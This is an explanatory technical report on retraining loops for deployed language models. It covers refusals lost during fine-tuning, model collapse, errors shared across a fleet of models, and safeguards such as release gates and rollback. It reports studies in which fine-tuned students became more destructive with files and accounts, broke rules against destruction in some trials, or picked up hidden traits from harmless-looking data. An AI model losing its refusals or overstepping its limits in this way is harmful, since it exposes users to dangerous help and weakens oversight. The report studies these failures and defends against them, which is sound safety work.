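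### Loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Developers train general models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A student that starts from one of these models usually inherits the refusals, but further training can weaken them. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning made models less safe but left them useful for other tasks.

The ordinary training loss measures only how well the student reproduces the new examples. Let $L_{\text{refuse}}$ be a loss that rises when the student stops refusing harmful requests. After one small step on the new task, it changes by approximately

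$$\Delta L_{\text{refuse}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{refuse}}^\top\nabla L_{\text{task}}.$$

If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, the student gets better at its task and worse at refusing. The task loss doesn't prevent this, and a slight tendency could add up over many steps, as in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment.

Recent experiments on related questions give mixed evidence. In a study by van der Weijden and colleagues, Qwen declined to name a favorite politician in about 20–25% of its answers before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on numbers from an ordinary teacher left this rate about the same, while fine-tuning on numbers from teachers that favored a politician lowered it. Both datasets would have looked equally harmless to a reader. Declining to name a politician is a much milder refusal than declining to help with a crime.

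Dang and colleagues found that even the harmless teacher's student became more destructive in the one-step test after fine-tuning. They attribute this to the form of the examples, which taught the student to name one action immediately. The increase nearly disappeared when the student could investigate first. When the instructions forbade destruction, most students broke the rule in only 0–3% of trials, although one condition reached 14.1%. These tests measure caution with files and accounts, so they can't show how often a fine-tuned student would obey a harmful request.

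A person who checked the training examples for this kind of fault would find nothing wrong with any of them, so it is more useful to check what the dataset leaves out. A reviewer of the training plan could notice that the dataset contains no requests the student should refuse, and add some as replay data. Replay kept the goblin habit from spreading in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, so it might also help preserve refusals.

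This case most closely matches a real fleet, because a student can lose its refusals without a biased teacher or a shared base model. The harm depends on what the student can do. If the bank's app accepts only the name of a category, a student that has lost its refusals can't give a customer dangerous instructions. An assistant that writes freely or runs commands can do much more harm.

A regression set drawn from ordinary traffic may not reveal the loss. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 200 requests has about an 82% chance of containing none ($0.999^{200}\approx0.82$). The student could then pass every test in the set without having to refuse anything.

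## Repeated training on model output and errors shared across a fleet

Most of the experiments on hidden traits and lost refusals trained each student only once. A retraining loop trains a new version every few weeks or even hours, so a small error may grow from one round to the next. If a company updates a whole fleet from one teacher, the same error can reach many models at once.

### Model collapse

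Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term "model collapse" for the decline that occurs when each generation of a model trains on data from the previous one. At first, the model loses rare cases (the tails of the distribution). Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. The main cause is that a finite sample can miss rare cases, so the next model can't learn them. Imperfect training and models too simple for the data can add errors.

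In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. Each model then read every 64-token block of its training data and wrote the next 64 tokens, producing a dataset of the same size to train the next model. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, was 34 after training on the real articles and 20 to 28 points higher for later models trained only on generated text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about the design of church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

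### The normal distribution

The simplest case needs no language model. Suppose the lengths of customers' messages follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. A program estimates the mean and variance from $n$ messages, generates $n$ new lengths from its estimates, and repeats the process on those. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(x_i-\bar x)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(x_i-\mu)^2-(\bar x-\mu)^2,$$

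where $\bar x$ is the sample's own mean. If the sample comes from a distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the first term on the right averages $\sigma^2$ and the second averages $\sigma^2/n$. Each round therefore multiplies the expected variance by $1-1/n$, and after $k$ rounds

$$\mathbb E[\sigma_k^2]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)^k\sigma_0^2.$$

With $n=100$, about 37% of the variance remains on average after 100 rounds. A typical run keeps only about 13%, but a few runs with unusually wide distributions raise the average.

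Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, because random gains and losses of the same percentage don't cancel out (a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99%). A typical run keeps about 36% of its starting variance after 100 rounds.

The estimated mean also drifts, and its root-mean-square error reaches about one original standard deviation after 100 rounds with the corrected variance. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this drift, not the shrinking variance, makes the total error in Shumailov and colleagues' theorem grow without limit. They found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which explains why researchers sometimes disagree about whether the same result shows collapse.

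Larger samples slow the process. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the normal distribution takes roughly $n$ rounds to collapse, where $n$ is the number of samples per round. With 10,000 samples per round, 100 rounds remove only about 1% of the expected variance. Rare cases can disappear much sooner. By the paper's formulas, a category with five examples in the original dataset has about a 42% chance of vanishing within ten rounds, while one with 50 examples has less than a 0.1% chance. The bank could therefore lose a rare category long before its average accuracy changed.

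This model leaves out new data, the removal of bad samples, and any record of earlier rounds except the latest estimates. The program also generates everything it trains on, while the bank's student only labels messages that customers wrote. But the program starts with the correct shape of the distribution, an advantage that no language model has.

### Replacing or accumulating data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that each round throws away the old data. They studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from $d$ input features. Each round adds $n$ examples, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the labels. For independent features of equal variance, the expected error on real data after $k$ rounds is

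$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2d}{n-d-1}\,k,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2d}{n-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^k\frac1{i^2}\le\frac{\sigma^2d}{n-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

When new data replace the old, each round adds the same amount of noise. When data accumulate, the examples from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the dataset, so their noise adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times its initial value with replacement and 1.63 times with accumulation. If each round generates more synthetic data but still discards the old data, the squared error reaches about 5.2 times its initial value after 100 rounds and continues to grow without limit.

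Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, which they trained from scratch in each round on short children's stories. Error rose when each round's model output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. Keeping the original stories was enough to prevent collapse, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them.

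Accumulation didn't prevent all losses. In a test with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

An operator may not need to keep much real data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that estimates of a normal distribution avoid collapse with any fixed share of real data, and even with a share that shrinks to zero slowly enough. But the estimate of the mean improves more slowly as the share falls, so a tiny share may help little over the number of retraining rounds a company will run.

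Schaeffer and colleagues argue that fully replacing old data is unrealistic for large models, whose developers keep it and add to it. They still consider the loss of rare cases a serious threat. A small student that trains only on last month's log is closer to the replacement case, and the reassuring results apply to it only if the operator keeps some of the original examples. Keeping everything also leaves faulty examples in the dataset until someone removes them.

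### How far filtering helps

Operators usually filter synthetic data before training on it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyzed this for linear regression with a verifier that accepts or rejects each example. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model's weights $\theta_k$ converge to the values $\theta_c$ at the center of the verifier's beliefs:

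$$\mathbb E\lVert\theta_k-\theta_c\rVert^2\to0.$$

If the true values are $\theta^\star$, the final error is therefore the verifier's bias, $\lVert\theta_c-\theta^\star\rVert$. Suppose the bias is 3. A model that starts with an error of 10 improves to 3, while one that starts with an error of 1 worsens to 3. A stricter filter changes how quickly the model reaches this final error but not its size.

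In one of Yi and colleagues' experiments, an image generator started with 500 pictures of handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, it trained on the 10% of its own pictures that a verifier rated most realistic. The best version scored 21.17 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures. But the strongest verifier had also trained on all 60,000, so it could pass on information from real pictures that the generator had never seen. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed. In a test on news summaries, the filter ranked the model's summaries by their similarity to the correct ones, but few companies would have correct summaries to compare against.

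*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that a filter can even cause collapse. The paper considers an organization, such as a hospital or bank, whose own data cover only part of the range of cases. If the organization keeps the synthetic examples closest to its own data, the variance shrinks to zero even when data accumulate. Golebiowski and colleagues use a rule with a similar bias, discarding texts unlike any accepted example, but the bias doesn't compound through the student's output because their teacher is fixed.

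Even a verifier that measures every error exactly can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, found that when training changes only some of a model's weights and freezes the rest, tightening the filter can first lower the model's error and then raise it. A strict filter leaves fewer examples, and mistakes in the frozen weights affect which examples pass. The result may not apply to LoRA adapters, which also leave the original weights frozen but can change the output of a whole layer.

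The disagreement over filtering is partly about what data the verifier has. Yi and colleagues' best verifier had far more real data than the generator, while Qiao and colleagues' had only a narrow slice. A bank that filters its student's answers with an LLM judge could be in either position. The bank can't tell which from the judge's approval rate, because that rate would also rise if the student learned the judge's mistakes.

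### When the student's answers return as labels

A fixed teacher that labels fresh requests from customers does not cause model collapse, because its answers don't depend on the student's. If the teacher mislabels 4% of messages in the first round, it will still mislabel 4% in the fiftieth, unless the messages change.

The situation changes if the bank uses its student's uncorrected answers as labels for the next version. Suppose clerks correct a share $c$ of the student's mistakes, the next student reproduces the rest, and each round of training adds new mistakes on a share $\epsilon$ of messages. The error rate $e_k$ then follows

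$$e_{k+1}=(1-c)\,e_k+\epsilon,$$

and settles at $\epsilon/c$. If training adds one percentage point per round and clerks correct half the mistakes, the error rate settles at 2%. If they correct a tenth, it settles at 10%. If they correct nothing, it rises by a point every round until most answers are wrong. This is only a rough model, since students don't copy every mistake and some new mistakes will replace old ones. It does show why even incomplete corrections matter so much in this type of loop.

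Rare categories are at particular risk. If the student stops using a category, the log will contain no approved examples of it, and the next student will be even less likely to use it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a related result for linear regression, in which repeatedly fitting a model to its predecessor's labels makes it lose part of the original signal.

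Restarting from the base model doesn't remove errors in the labels. *SIGMA* (2026) distinguishes loops that pass on only data from loops that pass on both data and weights. A restart, as in Pioneer Agent, stops the weights from being passed on, but the dataset can still get worse.

A company could move from one type of loop to the other without noticing. In the first cycle of NVIDIA's blueprint, the large teacher writes the logged answers that serve as labels. Once a small student replaces the teacher, new log entries contain the student's answers. If the company ran the software again on those entries, the student's answers would train its own successor. OpenAI's reuse of saved answers in later training was also a loop of this type, and it carried a habit forward instead of reducing variety. Such loops don't always do damage at once. CUA-Master's students kept improving over three rounds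 when they annotated their successors' data.

In a fleet, students can also learn from one another. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) represents this as a network in which each model trains on a weighted mixture of the models' outputs. A model that trains only on its own output is a special case. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that researchers have done little work on the long-term effects. If the bank pooled approved answers from all its students, an error in one student could spread to the others.

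### Errors that models share

A fleet with one teacher can share errors even if its students never train on each other's answers. Suppose three students each fail on 5% of messages. If their failures are independent, all three fail on the same message $0.05^3=0.0125\%$ of the time, or on 125 messages in a million. If they inherited the same mistakes from their teacher, all three fail on up to 5% of messages, or 50,000 in a million.

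Real models usually fall somewhere between these cases. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents the overlap by giving model $j$ a hidden score for each question,

$$Z_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j,$$

where $U$ is common to all models, $\xi_j$ is specific to one model, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores. Both $U$ and $\xi_j$ are standard normal variables, and a model errs when its score crosses a threshold. With $\rho=0.5$ and an error rate of 5% each, three models fail together on about 0.5% of questions. That is 40 times the rate for independent models.

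Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They used results from two public leaderboards with multiple-choice questions:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

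Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Switching to a more accurate teacher could therefore reduce a fleet's total errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by comparison with another good model.

Comparing the models' agreement with random choice overstates how related their errors are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract independent test takers too. A mistake in the answer key also makes two correct models appear to share an error. The figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by measuring how often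 both models give the same wrong answer among all cases where at least one is wrong.

More recent studies have found similar overlap on other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. For $m$ forecasters with equally large errors and an average correlation of $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

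$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of the same model were equivalent to about 1.4. The copies' joint forecasts were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy's 70.2%.

Voting helped little on questions about Colombian law either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them. But when models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the vote often picked that answer. Some of the gap between the vote and the best model is probably due to weak models rather than correlated errors.

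The evidence on model families is mixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between their errors, using measures that limit the influence of outliers. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others, though a modest family effect could be hard to detect with only 15 models. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found an effect of shared architecture. Both results suggest that buying models from different companies gives less independence than the number of companies implies.

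### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organizations rely on the same algorithm. Kim and colleagues review the research on this, which often uses hiring as its example. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can normally try another, but if every employer screens applicants with the same model, one error can exclude a person from every job.

Kim and colleagues simulated this with real résumés and job descriptions. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would receive no interview ($0.75^{20}\approx0.003$). When each firm used a randomly selected language model, about 20% received none. Some of these people may have been unsuitable for the job, so we can't count the whole 20% as errors. Peng and Garg had earlier found that monoculture can benefit applicants on average,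 because those who receive offers have more employers to choose from.

For a fleet, monoculture mainly changes how failures are distributed. If each of 100 students has a 5% chance of receiving a faulty update in a given month, and the faults are independent, about five students fail in a typical month and the other 95 keep working. If all 100 depend on the same teacher output, none fail in most months, but each month there is a 5% chance that they all fail together. The average is five failures a month in both cases, but in the second the company may have no working student to take over, and the months without failures give it little warning.

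### Why students cannot check one another

If a company checks for bad updates by looking for disagreement among its students' answers, it will miss mistakes that all the students make. Shared mistakes also make voting less useful. A majority vote of three students that each err on 5% of messages would be wrong on at most about 0.7% if their errors were independent, but on 5% if they all made the same mistakes.

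Suppose the bank's teacher model wrongly files "my refund went to a closed account" under "refund request", and three student models learn this error. Their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the teacher's original label. Using the teacher to judge the students' answers would only add another judgment from the same source. Comparing the students can still reveal problems in one student's training, such as a failed run or a corrupted adapter.

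A judge model can grade a related model inaccurately even if it doesn't favor that model's style. Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as correct and used them to grade other models. This overrated models less accurate than the judge, because their wrong answers were marked right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because their correct answers were marked wrong on questions the judge had got wrong. Such a judge can make a release gate's results misleading in the same way that NVIDIA's similarity scores can.

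These studies mostly compared general-purpose models. Students that train on one teacher's labels probably share even more errors, at least on the task they were trained on. A model from another company may catch some of these errors, but a better check uses information that doesn't come from a model. For example, the bank's payment records show whether a refund went to a closed account, whatever category the students assigned.

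## Release gates, human sampling, staged rollout and rollback

Payment records can expose mistakes that every student model shares, but only in the answers that someone checks against those records. Operators often test an update on a few hundred requests, which can easily miss a small fault. Engineers have proposed other safeguards, including separate tests for each type of risk, mathematical limits on what training can change, gradual releases, and records that let an operator undo an update. Most of these are still designs. Researchers have tested the limits on training in controlled experiments, but only with small networks or the last layers of larger ones. The evidence for each of the other proposals is at most a small trial or a company's own account.

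### What a small regression set misses

Suppose a regression set contains $n$ requests that the old version handled correctly, and the release gate allows up to $k$ failures. If an update breaks a share $p$ of all such requests and the set is a random sample of them, the update passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}.$$

Pioneer's acceptance rule allows two failures, and its regression set for CLINC150 had 198 requests. The table compares a gate of that size with two stricter ones.

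| Share of working requests that the update breaks | 198 examples, 2 failures allowed | 198 examples, none allowed | 1,000 examples, 2 failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% pass | 82% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 92% | 37% | 12% |
| 1% | 68% | 14% | 0.27% |
| 2% | 24% | 1.8% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.25% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The first gate stops nearly every update that breaks 5% of working requests, but an update that breaks 1% will probably pass. Allowing no failures stops more of the 1% updates, but it also rejects 18% of updates that break only one request in 1,000, some of which may repair far more than they break. The larger set is better both at stopping the 1% updates and at passing those that break one request in 1,000.

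Small faults add up across a fleet of models. For example, a hypothetical company that updates 50 models every week ships up to 2,600 updates a year. If 1% of them, or 26, each break 1% of working requests, about 18 will pass the first gate. These bad updates may not be spread evenly through the year, since one faulty teacher model can spoil many updates in the same week.

Harm to a single category is even harder to catch. About 200 examples spread over 30 categories leave six or seven for each. An update that breaks one in ten messages in one category, and nothing else, would pass at least 97% of the time.

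### Contracts and risk-based tests

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose separate requirements for each type of risk instead of one overall score. Their method is for companies that use a hosted model, which the provider can change without notice, but a company could also apply it to models it retrains itself.

The company first writes a production contract, a list of measurable requirements for the model's behavior. It then groups its test prompts by what could go wrong, and a compatibility gate compares each group's results with the contract. Any violation blocks the update until someone reviews it. For an assistant that writes code, Chishti and colleagues suggest a pass rate above 95% for database code, plus some mandatory tests. They also allow no security violations and no invalid output in JSON, a format that other programs read. The bank could likewise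 accept a few errors on refund messages but none on "card lost", where a delay might let a thief spend a customer's money.

How strict a zero-failure requirement is depends on the number and variety of the tests. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. That limit is about 11% for 25 tests, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Running the same prompt several times shows how much the answers vary, but reveals little about how the model handles other prompts.

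Chishti and colleagues tried the method by hand on seven Claude models, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. Code for authentication and databases stayed stable from model to model, while JSON tasks varied more, a difference that an overall score could have hidden. Some models returned empty output, and one wrapped its answers in extra data. In another test, Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every check one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. They suspect that the provider had changed something, but a single failure is weak evidence of a change because answers also varied between runs of the same prompt.

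The researchers chose their thresholds by intuition and call the trial exploratory. The trial shows that a company can write such a contract and find regressions with it. No update depended on the gate, so the trial doesn't show how many bad releases the gate would stop or how many good ones it would delay.

### Counting changed outcomes

A contract covers only the problems that someone thought of in advance. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a paper on weighing the costs and risks of deployed language models, propose a statistic that picks up unexpected changes too:

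$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr_x\big[g_t(x)\ne g_{t+1}(x)\big].$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is version $t$'s outcome for request $x$, such as answering, refusing, passing the request to a person or authorizing an action. For the bank, the outcome is the category. $D$ is the share of requests for which the old and new versions produce different outcomes.

Accuracy alone can hide a lot of change. If accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, the new version may have repaired 1% of answers and left the rest alone, in which case $D$ is 1%. Or it may have repaired all the old mistakes and made entirely new ones, in which case $D$ is 9%. For a sorting task, $D$ and the gain in accuracy $\Delta a$ together limit the share $b$ of requests that the update broke:

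$$b\le\frac{D-\Delta a}{2}.$$

With a gain of one percentage point, the update broke at most 1% of requests if $D$ is 3%, and at most 4% if $D$ is 9%.

Software can calculate $D$ without knowing any correct answers, so the bank could measure it on thousands of real messages. A high value gives reviewers a list of requests to inspect, but it doesn't prove that an update is bad. Abbas and colleagues point out that $D$ misses changes within one type of outcome. If a chatbot used to state the right deadline for a refund and now states the wrong one, $D$ counts no change because the chatbot answered both times. They therefore pair $D$ with a separate check of correctness.

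A model whose output is partly random will sometimes give different answers to the same request. An operator can run the old version twice on the same requests and use the rate at which its answers differ as a baseline. Abbas and colleagues propose the statistic as part of a conceptual framework and report no experiments with it.

### Updates with a guaranteed floor

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes software that restricts the training itself, whereas contracts and counts of changed outcomes test a candidate after training. The software looks for a region around the model's current weights where performance on the old task provably stays above a chosen minimum, then keeps every later update inside that region.

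The region is a box that gives each weight a lowest and a highest permitted value. For every set of weights $\theta'$ in the box, the method requires

$$\mathbb E\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big]\le\delta,$$

where $\phi$ is 1 when the model gets request $x$ with correct answer $y$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable error rate on the old task.

Suppose a model with two weights gives a message the score $w_1+2w_2$ and sorts the message correctly if the score is positive. With weights of 3 and 1, the score is 5. If each weight may move by up to 1, the lowest possible score is $2+2\times0=2$, so the model sorts this message correctly with any weights in the box. The software makes the same worst-case calculation, layer by layer, for a sample of old requests and enlarges the box as far as $\delta$ allows. If later training would move the first weight to 5.2, the software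 sets it to 4, the edge of the box.

The guarantee holds whatever the new data contains, even if a faulty teacher or an attacker wrote it. But it covers only the behavior that the operator measured, on the kind of requests in the sample. If the sample contains no requests that the student should refuse, the student could stop refusing such requests without leaving the box.

A finite sample also requires a safety margin. For $N$ random requests and a permitted chance of error $\beta$, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use

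$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

With 1,000 requests and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a guarantee of 90% accuracy on the sample becomes a guarantee of about 86% on future requests of the same kind.

The method does not guarantee that the model will learn the new task, because a box that forbids all change would also protect the old one. In one experiment, a small network learned to recognize some handwritten digits and then had to learn others. With the basic box, it reached 20% accuracy on the second task. When the researchers used some data from that task to decide which weights should be free to move, average accuracy rose to 73%, though results varied widely between runs. A retraining loop already has examples of the failures it is meant to repair, so it could use them to choose which weights to free.

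Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Training on two digit tasks took 43.2 seconds, compared with 16.1 seconds for ordinary training. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute most of the extra 27 seconds to calculating the box, but by their own figures that step took 12.9 seconds, less than half of the increase.

They also tested the method on hate speech and on the sentiment of texts in several languages. They left the language models unchanged and retrained only a single layer that takes a model's numerical summary of each text as input. The layer kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on its first dataset and often did about as well on new data as a layer trained by a standard method without guarantees.

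Extending the guarantee to a whole language model would be hard. The worst-case estimates grow looser with each layer, so the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change. A LoRA adapter that changes many layers would probably have the same problem. The method also fits poorly with Pioneer's practice of restarting from the base model, because the box surrounds the current weights and a fresh training run could end far outside it.

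### How many examples a person has to read

A person can look for faults in the training data before any candidate exists. If a share $q$ of a large batch is bad, a random sample of $n$ examples contains at least one bad example with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 95% gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}\approx\frac3q.$$

If 0.5% of a batch is bad, a reviewer has to check about 600 examples for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. A small batch requires somewhat fewer, such as 490 of the 1,254 examples in Pioneer's CLINC150 repair. At ten seconds each, 600 examples take an hour and 40 minutes. For 50 models updated weekly, that comes to 83 hours a week, or about two full-time jobs.

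If a reviewer notices only a share $s$ of the bad examples they read, the sample has to grow to about $3/(qs)$. With $s=0.5$, the reviewer needs about 1,200 examples, and the original 600 give only a 78% chance of noticing a bad one. If the fault leaves no visible sign, as in the number sequences that passed a preference for owls from one model to another, $s$ is close to zero and no practical sample is large enough.

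Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, can also lower $s$. Abbas and colleagues, citing Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), note that it affects experts as well as novices. Hiring more experienced reviewers may therefore not solve the problem. A batch that looks clean probably makes the bias worse, because a reviewer who approves every example is right 99.5% of the time when 0.5% of the examples are bad.

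Reviewers don't always defer to a model's judgment. NVIDIA's experts rejected most of the routing errors that an LLM judge had reported, but the judge was wrong so often that they had frequent reminders to look closely. An operator could reduce deference by asking reviewers to label each example before they see the teacher's label. It could also mix in a few deliberate errors to measure how many the reviewers catch.

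Reading a random sample is the most direct way to estimate how much of the batch is bad. If a careful reviewer finds nothing wrong in 600 examples, the operator can be 95% confident that less than 0.5% of the batch has a visible fault. The method is slow when faults are rare.

Reviewers find new damage much faster by checking answers that changed than by sampling from all answers. Suppose an update changes 2% of the student's answers, and half of those changes (1% of all answers) replace a right answer with a wrong one. Five changed answers chosen at random then have a 97% chance of including at least one new error. A random sample of all answers would need about 300 for similar odds. But checking only changed answers misses every mistake that both versions make, including any label that the teacher has always got wrong.

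Some operators may have time to review only high-risk updates, such as those that introduce a new teacher, add a category or let the student use a new tool. The framework of Abbas and colleagues supports this when the harm can be priced, because review should prevent more loss than it costs. At \$150 an hour, reading 600 examples costs \$250. If 1% of updates are harmful and a review stops half of those, it pays for itself when a harmful update causes an average loss of more than \$50,000. If 10% are harmful, the threshold is \$5,000. For severe harms, Abbas and colleagues set a fixed limit on how often they may occur instead of a price. In some fields, certain updates also need approval by law.

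Reviewing only high-risk updates works only if someone recognizes the risk beforehand. Few people would have considered a playful personality option high-risk before it made ChatGPT mention goblins frequently. For most fleets, the best use of limited review time is probably to read the answers that each update changed, plus a small random sample to look for older mistakes.

### Cisco's release platform

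*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco combines several of these checks. Cisco sells guardrails, software that screens messages to and from a language model and blocks attacks. It retrains the detection models as new attacks appear. Software generates many of the attack examples, and language models supply some of the labels, so the training data partly resembles data written by a teacher model. A bad update could block harmless messages and interrupt a customer's business.

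Cisco packages the detection models, the text-matching rules and the logic that combines their results into a single release that nobody can change afterward. A new release runs next to the old one, and a router sends each customer's requests to one or the other. To roll back, Cisco only has to send requests to the old release again.

A retrained model takes several days to weeks to reach customers:

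1. Engineers package the new version and run it next to the current one outside production.
2. The software tests it on a selected set of prompts.
3. Security analysts and the model's owners review the differences between the two versions.
4. They update the text-matching rules to correct systematic false alarms and other errors.
5. Once the remaining problems fall within acceptable limits, the new version enters production as a shadow deployment, while customers still get the old version's decisions.
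6. The team examines what the new version flags and whether it flags more than before.
7. Customers move to the new version gradually, and the old one remains available.

The release decision takes into account changes in false alarms, the share of attacks caught and the total number of messages flagged. Swanda and colleagues don't say who makes the final decision, but people clearly review the candidate before customers depend on it.

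Cisco can respond to an urgent attack sooner by adding a text-matching rule. A rule affects only messages that match its pattern, so its effects are easier to predict than a retrained model's. The software still scans all stored prompts with the new rule and reports what changed. The models haven't changed, so the software can reuse their saved scores for these prompts, and the scan needs little computation. The rule then protects customers while a new model trains.

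The platform needs very accurate labels. Swanda and colleagues warn that the error rate in labels for harmless messages must be lower than the false-alarm rate Cisco will accept. If the bank wanted to detect an error rate of 0.1% but 0.5% of its test labels were wrong, most apparent errors could come from the labels.

Shadow deployment suits guardrails because the operator can compare both versions' decisions on the same message. It requires more computing power, since both versions process every request. It also can't show how people would react to the new version. In a chat, the customer replies to the old version's answer. If a shadow agent decides to issue a refund, the software can record the decision but can't carry it out to see what happens next. When Cisco can't use customers' prompts, it relies on synthetic or previously collected ones.

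Swanda and colleagues write that production use has "validated the platform's effectiveness", but they don't report how many bad updates it stopped, how many customers had false alarms or how often Cisco rolled back. They also don't specify how many customers move at each stage or what would stop a release automatically.

### Canary releases and automatic stops

A canary release limits the number of customers exposed to a fault while the operator waits for evidence. Suppose the bank gets 10,000 messages a day, a new student raises the error rate from 4% to 6%, and correct labels arrive three days after each message. As calculated for OpenAI's updates, the bank needs about 1,900 labeled messages from each version to reliably detect a rise this large.

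If the new student handles 5% of messages, the bank collects 1,900 in just under four days, and the last labels arrive three days later. By then, the new student has made about 70 more mistakes than the old version would have. If the bank instead switched every customer at once, it would collect 1,900 messages within five hours but still wait three days for the last labels. By then, the new student would have made about 640 extra mistakes.

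The bank should choose the canary customers at random and compare them with customers who use the old version on the same days. Otherwise, a public holiday or a payment failure could look like an effect of the update. The bank should also keep each customer on one version, so that the app's behavior doesn't change from one message to the next.

If the student produces an invalid category or attempts an action that the production contract forbids, the router can automatically return all traffic to the old version without waiting for statistics. It should do the same if monitoring data stops arriving, because errors may then go unrecorded.

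Error rates need more care because they vary by chance. If the software tests for a worse error rate every hour, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, a harmless update has a 71% chance of triggering at least one alarm in a day, assuming the 24 tests are independent ($1-0.95^{24}\approx0.71$). The operator can set a stricter threshold or use a statistical method designed for repeated tests.

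After a stop, the loop should also pause retraining until someone finds the cause, so that the next cycle doesn't produce a similar candidate.

Very fast retraining loops leave little time for these safeguards. At Cursor's pace of one release every five hours, a fault that takes three days to become apparent could remain in service through 14 further releases. The operator would then have to work out which release introduced it.

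### What an operator has to store

*LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how companies keep language models up to date, proposes that every release come with an evidence package of test results, known regressions and diagnostic information. It also proposes keeping a change log that records what changed, when and why, who approved it and how it affected the model's behavior, and saving versions of the adapters, teacher-written data, test sets and training settings.

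For the bank, a complete record would include:

| Stored item | Use after a faulty update |
|---|---|
| Weights or adapter, and the exact base model | Restoring the old behavior immediately |
| Training examples, with the source of each | Finding and withdrawing the faulty ones |
| Teacher's version, settings and dates of use | Identifying other students that may have the same fault |
| Prompts for the teacher, judge and student | Finding a faulty instruction and restoring the earlier one |
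| Test sets, results and thresholds | Learning why the update passed and improving the gate |
| Approvals and release times | Finding the customers who received bad answers |

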